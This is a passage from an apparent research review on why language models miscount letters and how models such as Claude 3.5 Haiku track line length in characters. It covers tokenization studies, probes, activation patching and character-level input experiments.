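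The contrast between the two properties is real, but its scope is narrow because every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens. The correlations compare words split into two tokens with words split into three. A correlation near zero shows that the number of tokens makes little difference, but it leaves open whether the model would count better if it received the letters one by one.

The number of tokens in a word may also have two effects that cancel out. If the word is a single token, the model doesn't have to add letter counts across tokens, but it has to know the spelling of a longer token.

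The correlation with the true count suggests that counting gets harder as the count goes up, but a model that always answered 1 without counting would produce the same pattern. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to count too low, which fits both explanations.

### The dispute over tokenization

Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) gave four models the same kinds of task with letters and with words. The models were right 51% to 63% of the time when counting letters in a word, and 91% to 98% of the time when counting words in a text. People scored 98% or more on both. Shin and Kaneko blame training on tokens, which gives models little chance to learn about the characters inside each token.

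This comparison never varies the tokenizer, and letters in a word differ from words in a sentence in other ways too. Shin and Kaneko also found that the models did badly when they had to insert or delete a word at a numbered position, although whole words are much closer to the units the models receive. They take this as a sign that token-level training may not be the full explanation. The idea has stayed popular, though. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute newer models' low scores on the inner structure of words and characters to "tokenizer blindness", again without changing the tokenizer.

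Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, varied how the text was split into tokens. They generated random strings of a's and b's and wrote each one in four ways. With nothing between the letters, the string splits into tokens of two to four letters. With spaces or commas between them, each letter gets its own token, though that token often includes the separator. With quotation marks and commas, each letter is a token by itself. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini counted the a's correctly when it had to answer directly.

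| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30.1% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 16.1% | 7.5% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 15.8% | 7.9% |

Separating the letters nearly doubled accuracy on the shortest strings, which is good evidence that grouping them hurts accuracy. It made little difference on the longest strings, where accuracy stayed near 10% at best. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 3% to 4%. A model that receives every letter separately can therefore still fail to count them in one pass. Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion that tokenization is crucial on large gains that appeared when the model was also allowed to write out its count step by step.

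Their strings were also not words. Knowing the letters in *berry* often helps a model during training, but knowing those in *abaa* hardly ever does, so grouping letters into tokens probably lowers accuracy more on these strings than on ordinary text.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, ran a similar experiment on 500 English words and found no benefit. They tested nine models, eight of them open. In one version, they overrode the tokenizer so that the word entered the network as single-character tokens, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, and they conclude that tokenization is not the cause.

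Models rarely see words spelled out in single characters during training, so they may not be able to use them. Xu and Ma partly answer this objection. When they gave models film reviews spelled out this way, the models could still tell positive reviews from negative ones with only a small loss of accuracy, which suggests they can read such input at least well enough to get the gist.

A more serious problem is the choice of questions. Xu and Ma always asked about a letter that does occur in the word, and the average correct answer was 1.22. For the average to be that low, the answer must have been 1 for at least 77% of the words. Answering 1 every time would have beaten eight of the nine models, which scored between 27% and 61%. Only GPT-4o did better, with 82%. So few of the questions involve adding up that we can't learn much from the test about what helps models count.

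Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, also consider tokenization a minor factor. They asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. The rarity of a word made no difference. Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.45 to 0.72) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30).

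Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word and found similar error rates whether both were in the same token, as in *berry*, or in different tokens. The models also rarely listed letters that were not in the word, so they mostly identified the letters correctly but made mistakes in counting them.

This is good evidence that adding across tokens is not the main difficulty. But as in CharBench, the letters were inside tokens in both cases. The models also wrote out part of the spelling by replying with a list of letters and counts, so the results don't strictly measure a single pass.

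Two studies from 2026 test counting without involving letters. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Each "apple" is one token, so tokenization does not obscure the items being counted. Three of the five models still failed, including Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 8, and the larger Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 14.

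In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Every model did 7 to 24 percentage points better when they replaced common words with random strings, which take about four times as many tokens. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but more tokens per item did not make counting harder.

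So models can fail to count things that tokenization doesn't hide. Tokenization may still be partly responsible for errors with letters, because a model has to know the letters before it can count them. The cleanest evidence on this point comes from training experiments that changed only how the network learned about letters. In the experiments by Cosma and colleagues and by Sims and colleagues, small models became much better at letter tasks.

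Repeated letters and tokenization both seem to cause errors. For common words and capable models, repeated letters cause more trouble than the way the word is split. Tokenization matters more for unfamiliar strings and for positions inside long tokens.

### Following a count through the network

A model that encodes a word's letters but outputs the wrong count might still encode the right count internally. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, searched for the right count in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with two to nine billion parameters. They used 10,000 prompts that each leave only one token to predict, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing among them would be right a third of the time.

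The models did little better than that. Accuracy was close to 33% for the basic versions and about 40% for those with post-training. The basic versions of Qwen and Gemma answered 1 almost every time, and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

In CharBench, by contrast, Mistral-7B reached 72% with a similar number of parameters. Much of the gap may come from the mix of correct answers. Most letters in short words occur only once, so a model that habitually answers 1 is often right. Mistral-7B's accuracy also tended to fall as the true count rose, with a correlation of −0.53, the strongest of the seven models.

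Datta and colleagues next trained probes to read the count from the models' internal vectors. For each letter and each layer, a probe multiplies the vector h by a table of learned weights W:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

The result z contains one score for each possible count, and the probe's answer is the count with the highest score. The training set had up to 1,000 words for each count and shared no words or tokens with the test set.

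At individual tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. At the last token of a word, where they predicted the total for the whole word, they were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of all the models. Kaushal and Mahowald's yes-or-no probes could not distinguish one r from two, so these results go further. They suggest that the networks contain something like Boman's table of letter counts, and that they combine the entries for a word's tokens at its last token.

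Probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B fell below 80% at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information is lost by that point. Still, the probes recovered the right count far more often than the model gave it.

To find out where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It applies the network's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. They tracked the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the correct one:

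$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct})$$

The gap widened mostly in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, that layer's attention step added about 9 percentage points, and its MLP, which processes each position separately, added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points and its attention step added almost nothing. Datta and colleagues call these parts "negative circuits" and conclude that they suppress the correct answer.

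The gap could rise late even if the model never favoured the correct count. Datta and colleagues used about 100 cases in which the model ended up wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the last layer. It also stays near zero while neither number is likely, so it would rise late if the model settled on an answer only in its last layers. The rise doesn't have to come from a fall in the probability of the right answer, because a rise in the probability of "1" also widens the gap.

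### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers replace one of the network's vectors and check whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

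Datta and colleagues did the same with letter counts. One of their pairs differs only in the letter. "The number of a's in apple is" should lead to 1, and "The number of p's in apple is" should lead to 2. They call the first prompt clean and the other corrupted, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the clean prompt, save all its internal vectors and measure how strongly the model favours 1.
2. They run the corrupted prompt and again measure how strongly the model favours 1, although the right answer is now 2.
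3. They run the corrupted prompt once more, replace one vector with its saved counterpart from the clean run, and measure the preference for 1 a third time.
4. They repeat this for other layers and positions, and for separate parts of each layer.

The measure of preference, Δ, is the model's raw score for 1 minus the average of its raw scores for the two likeliest wrong answers. With Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for its values in steps 1 to 3, a replacement restores this share of the original preference:

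$$\frac{\Delta_3 - \Delta_2}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}$$

Suppose Δ is 2 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one, and replacing a vector raises the corrupted value to 0.5. The replacement has then restored 1.5 of the 3 points lost, a fraction of 0.5. A fraction of 0 means the vector made no difference, and a negative fraction means inserting it pushed the model further from the clean answer.

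The replacements showed that information moves from the word and the letter to later positions, starting in the middle layers. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and Datta and colleagues found none that specialized in passing on letter counts. Effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers. One head in a late layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which they take as further support for suppression.

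Patching shows that a vector matters for a particular contrast between two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the conclusions can change with the measure used and the way the prompt is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn of pitfalls in choosing a measure.

For the patching experiments, Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model leaned towards the right answer on the clean prompt. These experiments therefore mostly describe how the network works when it favours the right answer, and give only indirect evidence about why it fails. The logit lens results, by contrast, come from cases in which the model answered wrongly.

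### Whether the model knows the answer

Datta and colleagues conclude that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally yet fail to express it". The probes alone can't establish this, since the network may not use the information they detect. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this problem as a main limitation of the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing.

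Experiments on other tasks show that a probe can read information that the model makes little use of. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which researchers removed part-of-speech information from a model's vectors. A probe could easily read this information, but removing it didn't always affect the model's predictions much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only weak overlap between the features a probe relied on most and those that drove the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the shared features changed far more answers than removing those that only the probe used.

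A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the count. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may instead be recognizing individual words. For letter counts, word length is an obvious candidate, since a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with none. Length alone is unlikely to yield 80% accuracy, but it could contribute.

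Datta and colleagues argue that their probes can't have memorized the answers, because the test words were new. But their rule for separating training and test words still allows *banana* in one set and *bananas* in the other. When Itzhak and Levy removed such related words from the training set, their scores roughly halved.

Even if the probes do read the count itself, the model may not be able to use it in that form. Datta and colleagues trained separate probes for each letter, but the model has only one set of output weights for the token "2", which must work whether the question is about r's or e's. If the network stores the two counts in different ways, two probes can learn to read them while the output step can't read either. The model would still have to work out the answer from the stored counts.

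One way to test the suppression claim is to disable the parts that supposedly suppress the count and see whether the model then answers correctly. Datta and colleagues did not try to repair the errors, but the two studies of lists did something similar. In Venkatesh's models, probes could read the number of repeated words almost perfectly even when the models answered incorrectly. An MLP about 85% to 93% of the way through the network wrote in the wrong number. Switching it off changed the answer, so the MLP helps cause the error, but a changed answer isn't necessarily correct.

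When the models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues miscounted a list, a probe still recovered the right number 85% to 96% of the time. The researchers then reversed and halved the output of a late MLP to counteract its push towards the wrong answer. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on lists of odd length in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In one set of trials with Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. It should have worked better if a single faulty component were all that kept the models from giving the correct count.

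The safer conclusion is therefore that these models contain enough information to work out the count but often fail to turn it into an answer. Late layers contribute to the failure, but the experiments don't show that they override an answer the model had already reached.

The results may not apply to larger models either. Datta and colleagues found the same failures in models with seven to nine billion parameters as in those with two or three billion, and infer that greater size doesn't help, but that range is narrow. GPT-4o counted letters correctly in 89% of CharBench questions while giving only a number, so at least one model could often produce the correct count in a single pass.

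## How a model tracks the length of a line in characters

Line length matters more often for predicting ordinary text than the number of r's in a word, which a model seldom needs to know. Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often keep each line within a fixed number of characters, so a model will predict such text better if it can tell when a line is near that limit. People can see the right-hand margin, but a model's token numbers don't show how many characters each token takes up.

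*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2024, solves this problem. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, and the main one in this study is a curve inside the network that encodes how many characters the current line has so far.

### Room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

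Two of the study's prompts illustrate the task. Both describe engineers choosing a chemical element, in lines of at most 50 characters, though neither prompt mentions that limit. The first ends mid-line with "element with atomic number 13, also called", so the next word should be "aluminum". In the second, the atomic number is 50, so the next word should be "tin". Both unfinished lines have 42 characters. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" makes 51, so the model should start a new line first.

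The model therefore needs the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the lines, and the length of a word it has not yet written. It has to infer the width from earlier lines. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The second line has 47 characters and doesn't narrow the range. Even a perfect count would leave some doubt, because "aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

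To test Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in a varied collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Adding up token lengths

The length of a line is the sum of the lengths of its tokens, for the same reason that letter counts add up in Boman's proposition. The network needs the length of each token and a way to add them.

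Token embeddings already contain information about each token's length in characters. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length, from one to 14 characters, the averages formed a regular, roughly circular pattern.

Attention does most of the adding, which is slightly surprising, because an attention head computes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and an average is not a sum. The study describes an idealized head that gets around this. By default, the head puts all its weight on the last line break. Each token after the break takes a small fixed share of the weight, α. The line break contributes zero to the output, and a token contributes its length, ℓ. After j tokens the output is

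$$(1 - \alpha j)\cdot 0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_i = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ell_i$$

which is proportional to the number of characters in the line. If α is 0.02, this works for lines of up to 50 tokens, after which the head has no weight left to hand out.

Haiku's heads are cruder than this. One head in the first layer keeps its weight on the line break for about four tokens, then spreads it over roughly the last four to eight tokens. While the weight is on the line break, the head's output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards it indicates about 40, the total for eight tokens of five characters each. Short tokens lower this estimate and long ones raise it. Other heads switch at different distances from the line break.

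Much of the calculation is therefore an estimate based on the number of tokens and their average length, corrected for unusually short or long tokens. Combining several heads makes the estimate fairly accurate. The five most important heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

### The count as a curve

A probe applied after the second layer (layer 1 in the study, which numbers layers from 0) predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the count that the prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a set of probes to choose among the 150 possible counts, and these had a typical error of 5 too.

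Although the first probe outputs a single number, the network stores the count across several dimensions rather than as one number that grows with the line. The numbers in a vector can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as two coordinates locate a point on a sheet of paper and three locate it in a room. Haiku's vectors have many more coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which the resulting 150 points differed most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation.

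The points lie in order along a twisting curve, rather than the straight line they would form if the network stored the count as a single number. Plotted in just three of the six directions, the curve looks like a coiled spring. A coil fits many well-separated points into a small region. A straight line with 150 distinguishable points would need either very large vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring points. The network also rescales its vectors as it goes, so differences in their size are a poor way to store information.

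The study began with a different description of the same curve. A separate tool had broken Haiku's vectors down into 10 million recurring components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ten of them track the position in the line. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one active feature covers counts of about 35 to 55 characters and another covers about 45 to 65. As a line gets longer, each feature fades while the next one rises, and features at higher counts cover wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, nerve cells in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

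The number ten may reflect the tool as much as the model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that tools of this kind often split a curved representation into redundant fragments, but Gurnee's team found very similar features with three dictionaries of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues also describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because researchers don't yet know whether real vectors meet the strict mathematical definition.

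An error of 5 characters could change the decision in either prompt, since "aluminum" is one character too long and "tin" fits with four to spare. But that is the error after the second layer, and the study found that the vectors for neighbouring counts become easier to tell apart over the next two layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The vector at each line break encodes the length of the line that just ended. The network has to compare this length with the number of characters so far in the current line to determine how much room is left.

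An attention head makes such comparisons by computing a score for each earlier position. To get each score, it converts the vectors at the current and earlier positions into two shorter lists of numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It copies more information from positions with higher scores.

A clock face shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose the count is a clock hand at angle a, and the width is a hand at angle b. The coordinates of their tips are (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b), so the score is

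$$\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a - b)$$

The score is highest when the two hands point the same way, whatever the width. If the head first turns the count's hand forward by a small angle ε, the score becomes cos(a + ε − b), which is highest when the count is slightly below the width. The head then responds most strongly just before the line runs out. If the count and width were plain numbers, the score would be their product, which keeps growing as the line gets longer instead of peaking near the width. A single clock hand returns to its starting point after a full turn, so some distant counts would be hard to tell apart. The extra dimensions of Haiku's curve reduce that problem.

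Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this and named them boundary heads. Before a boundary head converts the vectors, the directions for a count and the matching width have a similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical. Afterward, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

One boundary head alone would leave some distances hard to tell apart. The first that the researchers describe gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Two other heads in the same layer turn the curve by different amounts, so one head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining and the other's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range.

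### Choosing between the word and the line break

So far, the network has computed only how much room is left on the line. Whether it breaks the line also depends on the next word, which it predicts separately. In the aluminum prompt, features for the approaching boundary and for the word "aluminum" together activate another feature, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

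About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary in almost perpendicular directions. This works like a map, where a point's distance east doesn't interfere with its distance north. If r is the number of characters remaining and n is the length of the next word, the word fits when

$$r - n \geq 0$$

On the map, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't, and a network can easily compute which side of a straight line a point is on. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. Given one place where the line of text should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

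This explanation covers only the most likely next word. A more thorough model could take the probability of every word that is too long and transfer it to the line break, but the researchers found no sign that Haiku does this. They also don't establish how Haiku handles words of several tokens, or how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### Changing the count and watching the output

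To check whether the network uses the count, the researchers first erased the directions that encode it in an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Erasing the same number of random directions had little effect.

Next, they replaced the count in the aluminum prompt. With μ₄₂ for the average vector at a count of 42 and μ_c for the average at some other count c, they changed the network's vector a to

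$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

in three early layers, with a matching change at the token before. Changing only the six directions of the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the number of characters remaining, later in the network, also changed the prediction. This is stronger evidence than the letter-counting studies could offer, because the output changed in line with the inserted number.

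In the third test, Gurnee and colleagues used their explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that measure line lengths also respond to the characters @@, which programmers' tools use to mark positions in lists of changes to a file. In those lists, it can make sense to count from the @@ instead of the line break. The researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads put some of their attention on the @@, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break.

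They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of the line break only moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols or separators, and they also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the line breaks. The researchers call these insertions "visual illusions". Inserting @@ also misled Haiku when it was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

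### The same count in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the curve in downloadable models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers several model families, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table shows how often a model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged and how well the best probe could read the character count.

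| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the best probe | Layer of that probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |

The stronger models showed smooth curves like Haiku's, though the probes were less accurate and did best in somewhat later layers. A model can fail to predict line breaks correctly even when a probe can read the character count from it. The probe for Pythia-160m did slightly better than the one for Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicted far fewer of the breaks.

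Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, reproduced the structure in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they averaged the vectors separately for each combination of position and line width, the averages formed a surface rather than a single curve. This suggests that the early layers don't keep the count entirely separate from the width. Gurnee's team had seen hints of the same thing in Haiku, where some counting features respond more strongly in wide lines.

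Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the erasure test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing three directions from one early layer greatly increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions did not. Even the intact model placed line breaks an average of 13.5 characters from the correct position, over line widths of up to 300 characters. The average error was 32.9 characters when the model had only one to three earlier lines.

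Todd and colleagues then trained the model further in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. The other method ignored the model's answers and only pushed its internal vectors closer to a perfect coil, which reduced the error to 7.3. However, copying just the tidier coil into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The model needs the coil to place line breaks, but training must have improved other parts of the process too, so the second method is weaker support for the geometric explanation than the 7.3 figure alone suggests.

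### Why models learn line lengths

Text with fixed-width lines offers plenty of evidence about token lengths, much more than ordinary text offers about spelling. Each line break shows that the tokens before it fit on the line and that the next word would not have. A model that misjudges lengths will therefore put breaks in the wrong places, and training will correct it.

The results for open models fit this explanation. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7% of line breaks, while Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% with only about a quarter as many parameters. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, including how much formatted text each model had seen. The two model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that training data is the main cause.

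Knowing a token's length requires much less information than knowing its spelling. A model could learn that GPT-4o's token 101830 takes up eleven characters, including the space before "strawberry", without learning that any of them is an r. When a model adds up many token lengths, its errors can also partly cancel out if it takes one token to be a character too long and another a character too short. Haiku learned, without receiving single characters, to estimate how much space text takes up, but this doesn't imply that it can count the r's in a word. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that is common in training data and that the model does well because they expected its mechanism to be clearer, and rarer tasks may have no such mechanism.

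Models do seem to reuse this mechanism. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) is a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by a team that includes two of the same researchers. It identifies three attention heads that respond more and more strongly as a sentence approaches a requested number of words. The heads compare position and target length using the same kind of curves as Haiku's boundary heads.

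The heads also work when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the start of a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length. In ordinary text, the heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. It is less clear that they count characters. The requested sentence lengths were in words, and the number of tokens in a random string is roughly proportional to the number of characters, so counting tokens could produce similar results.

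## Giving a token model single characters, and getting single bytes from it

When Haiku counted the characters in a line, it received the text in its tokenizer's usual tokens, but a network can also take text split in other ways. A byte-level vocabulary includes every byte, so a program can skip the merges and pass the network one token per letter. Another program can convert the network's next-token probabilities into next-byte probabilities. Neither method involves training. StochasTok, by contrast, varies how it splits text into tokens during training.

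### One string, many token sequences

A BPE tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. "Strawberry" has nine gaps between its ten letters, and each may or may not be a token boundary. That gives 2⁹, or 512, possible splits, though some use pieces that aren't in the vocabulary. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, counted 78 ways to write "Hello, world" in GPT-2's tokens. The model is normally trained on only one of them.

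In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks. Instead of the usual tokens, they gave the models prompts split either at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
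| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because at least half the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. It kept 42% of its original score, but guessing alone would give about 25% on the test. Qwen's result is much harder to attribute to guessing, since it still answered 83.8% of the same questions correctly.

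Single characters even helped Llama with some tasks. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting a word's most common letter, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at matching code to a description. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. But on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-editing tasks, single characters lowered all three models' scores by 6 to 15 percentage points. Separate letters evidently don't make every letter task easier, which fits the mixed results of the earlier counting experiments.

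### Fragments that look like typos

Models without post-training do much worse when they have to write a reply. Given a recipe request split into single characters, one began its reply "I aam glade tio hear". It had roughly identified the topic of the request but couldn't respond in normal English.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models recognize the words but take them to be misspelled. A basic model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own, while a model trained to follow instructions doesn't copy the style of the request. In support, they found that the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a split-up word in its correct form 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the post-trained version (92.0%). When given one word with a real typo and another that was merely split into unusual tokens, both versions did little better than guessing at which was misspelled.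 A model that couldn't do this kind of question at all would also score near 50%, so the strange replies are better evidence.

The explanation makes sense because, in ordinary text, a tokenizer splits a common word into odd fragments mainly when someone has mistyped it, as with *dicionary*. A model can learn from this that such fragments indicate typos.

Post-training helps by separating the request from the reply. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base Llama model on instructions and answers, 79% of the words it wrote in response to single-character prompts were common English words. When they left out the markers between instruction and answer, 7% were.

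### Rebuilding words from their letters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three models to see how they process single characters. They suspected that the network first reassembles the letters into words and then proceeds as usual.

To measure this, they took the vector at each character's position and compared it with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They kept the five best matches at each position and pooled them over the whole prompt. If T is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced and P is the pool of matches at some layer, the recovery score for that layer is

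$$R = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

A score of 1 means that every normal token appeared somewhere. The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and the highest recovery score in any layer.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
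| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma recovers most of the words in its early layers. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers. Yang and colleagues argue that early recovery is what matters, because the later layers need the words to interpret the question.

They tested this by removing the recovered words. At the positions of a word's letters, they subtracted the part of each vector that points along that word's output embedding, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. This lowered accuracy substantially when they started in an early layer but had little effect when they started late. But starting earlier also changes more layers, so it would probably lower accuracy more whatever they removed. Gurnee and colleagues compared their erasures with removing random directions, and a similar comparison would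 make this result more convincing.

The other test blocks attention within a word, so the letters of "France" can still exchange information with the rest of the prompt but not with each other. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models and on all four sets of questions. Starting the block in early layers also reduced accuracy much more than starting it in late layers.

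For example, when a question about the capital of France was split into single characters, a model normally gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", this fell to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

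### Whether this is character-level reasoning

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness to single characters "does not arise from direct character-level reasoning". The evidence for this is fairly good in Gemma, because the words appear early and preventing the letters from combining does specific damage.

Qwen fits less well, because it lost the least accuracy on ARC-Easy although only about half its words were ever recovered. It may be able to answer without many of the words, or it may represent them in a form that the measure misses. The second seems more likely, because the score was 0.86 for Qwen's two-letter tokens but only 0.39 for those with five or more letters, and the model would have had to do this well without most of the long words. Mistral-7B recovered words in much the same pattern as Qwen but lost 58.4 points. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered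 more words early and lost less accuracy, but recovery doesn't reliably predict accuracy loss across families.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. All four benchmarks consist of questions about science or common sense, which don't depend on individual letters. Naming the capital of France, for example, doesn't require spelling "France". Rebuilding words from letters is useful for a network trained on words when it answers such questions, but doing so doesn't show that it discards the letters or can't use them when a question is about spelling. Llama's improvement at counting letters suggests that it can make some use of them.

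In these experiments, then, characters are native as input, but for questions about meaning, the main units of computation still seem to be words.

### From token probabilities to character probabilities

On the output side, a token model gives a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities also determine how likely each next character is. Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *ab*, and suppose that a trained model gives these probabilities:

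| | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After the token *a* | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The 0.02 is low because the tokenizer always merges *a* and *b* into *ab*, so the model never saw the token *a* followed by the token *b* in training, even if the string "ab" was common.

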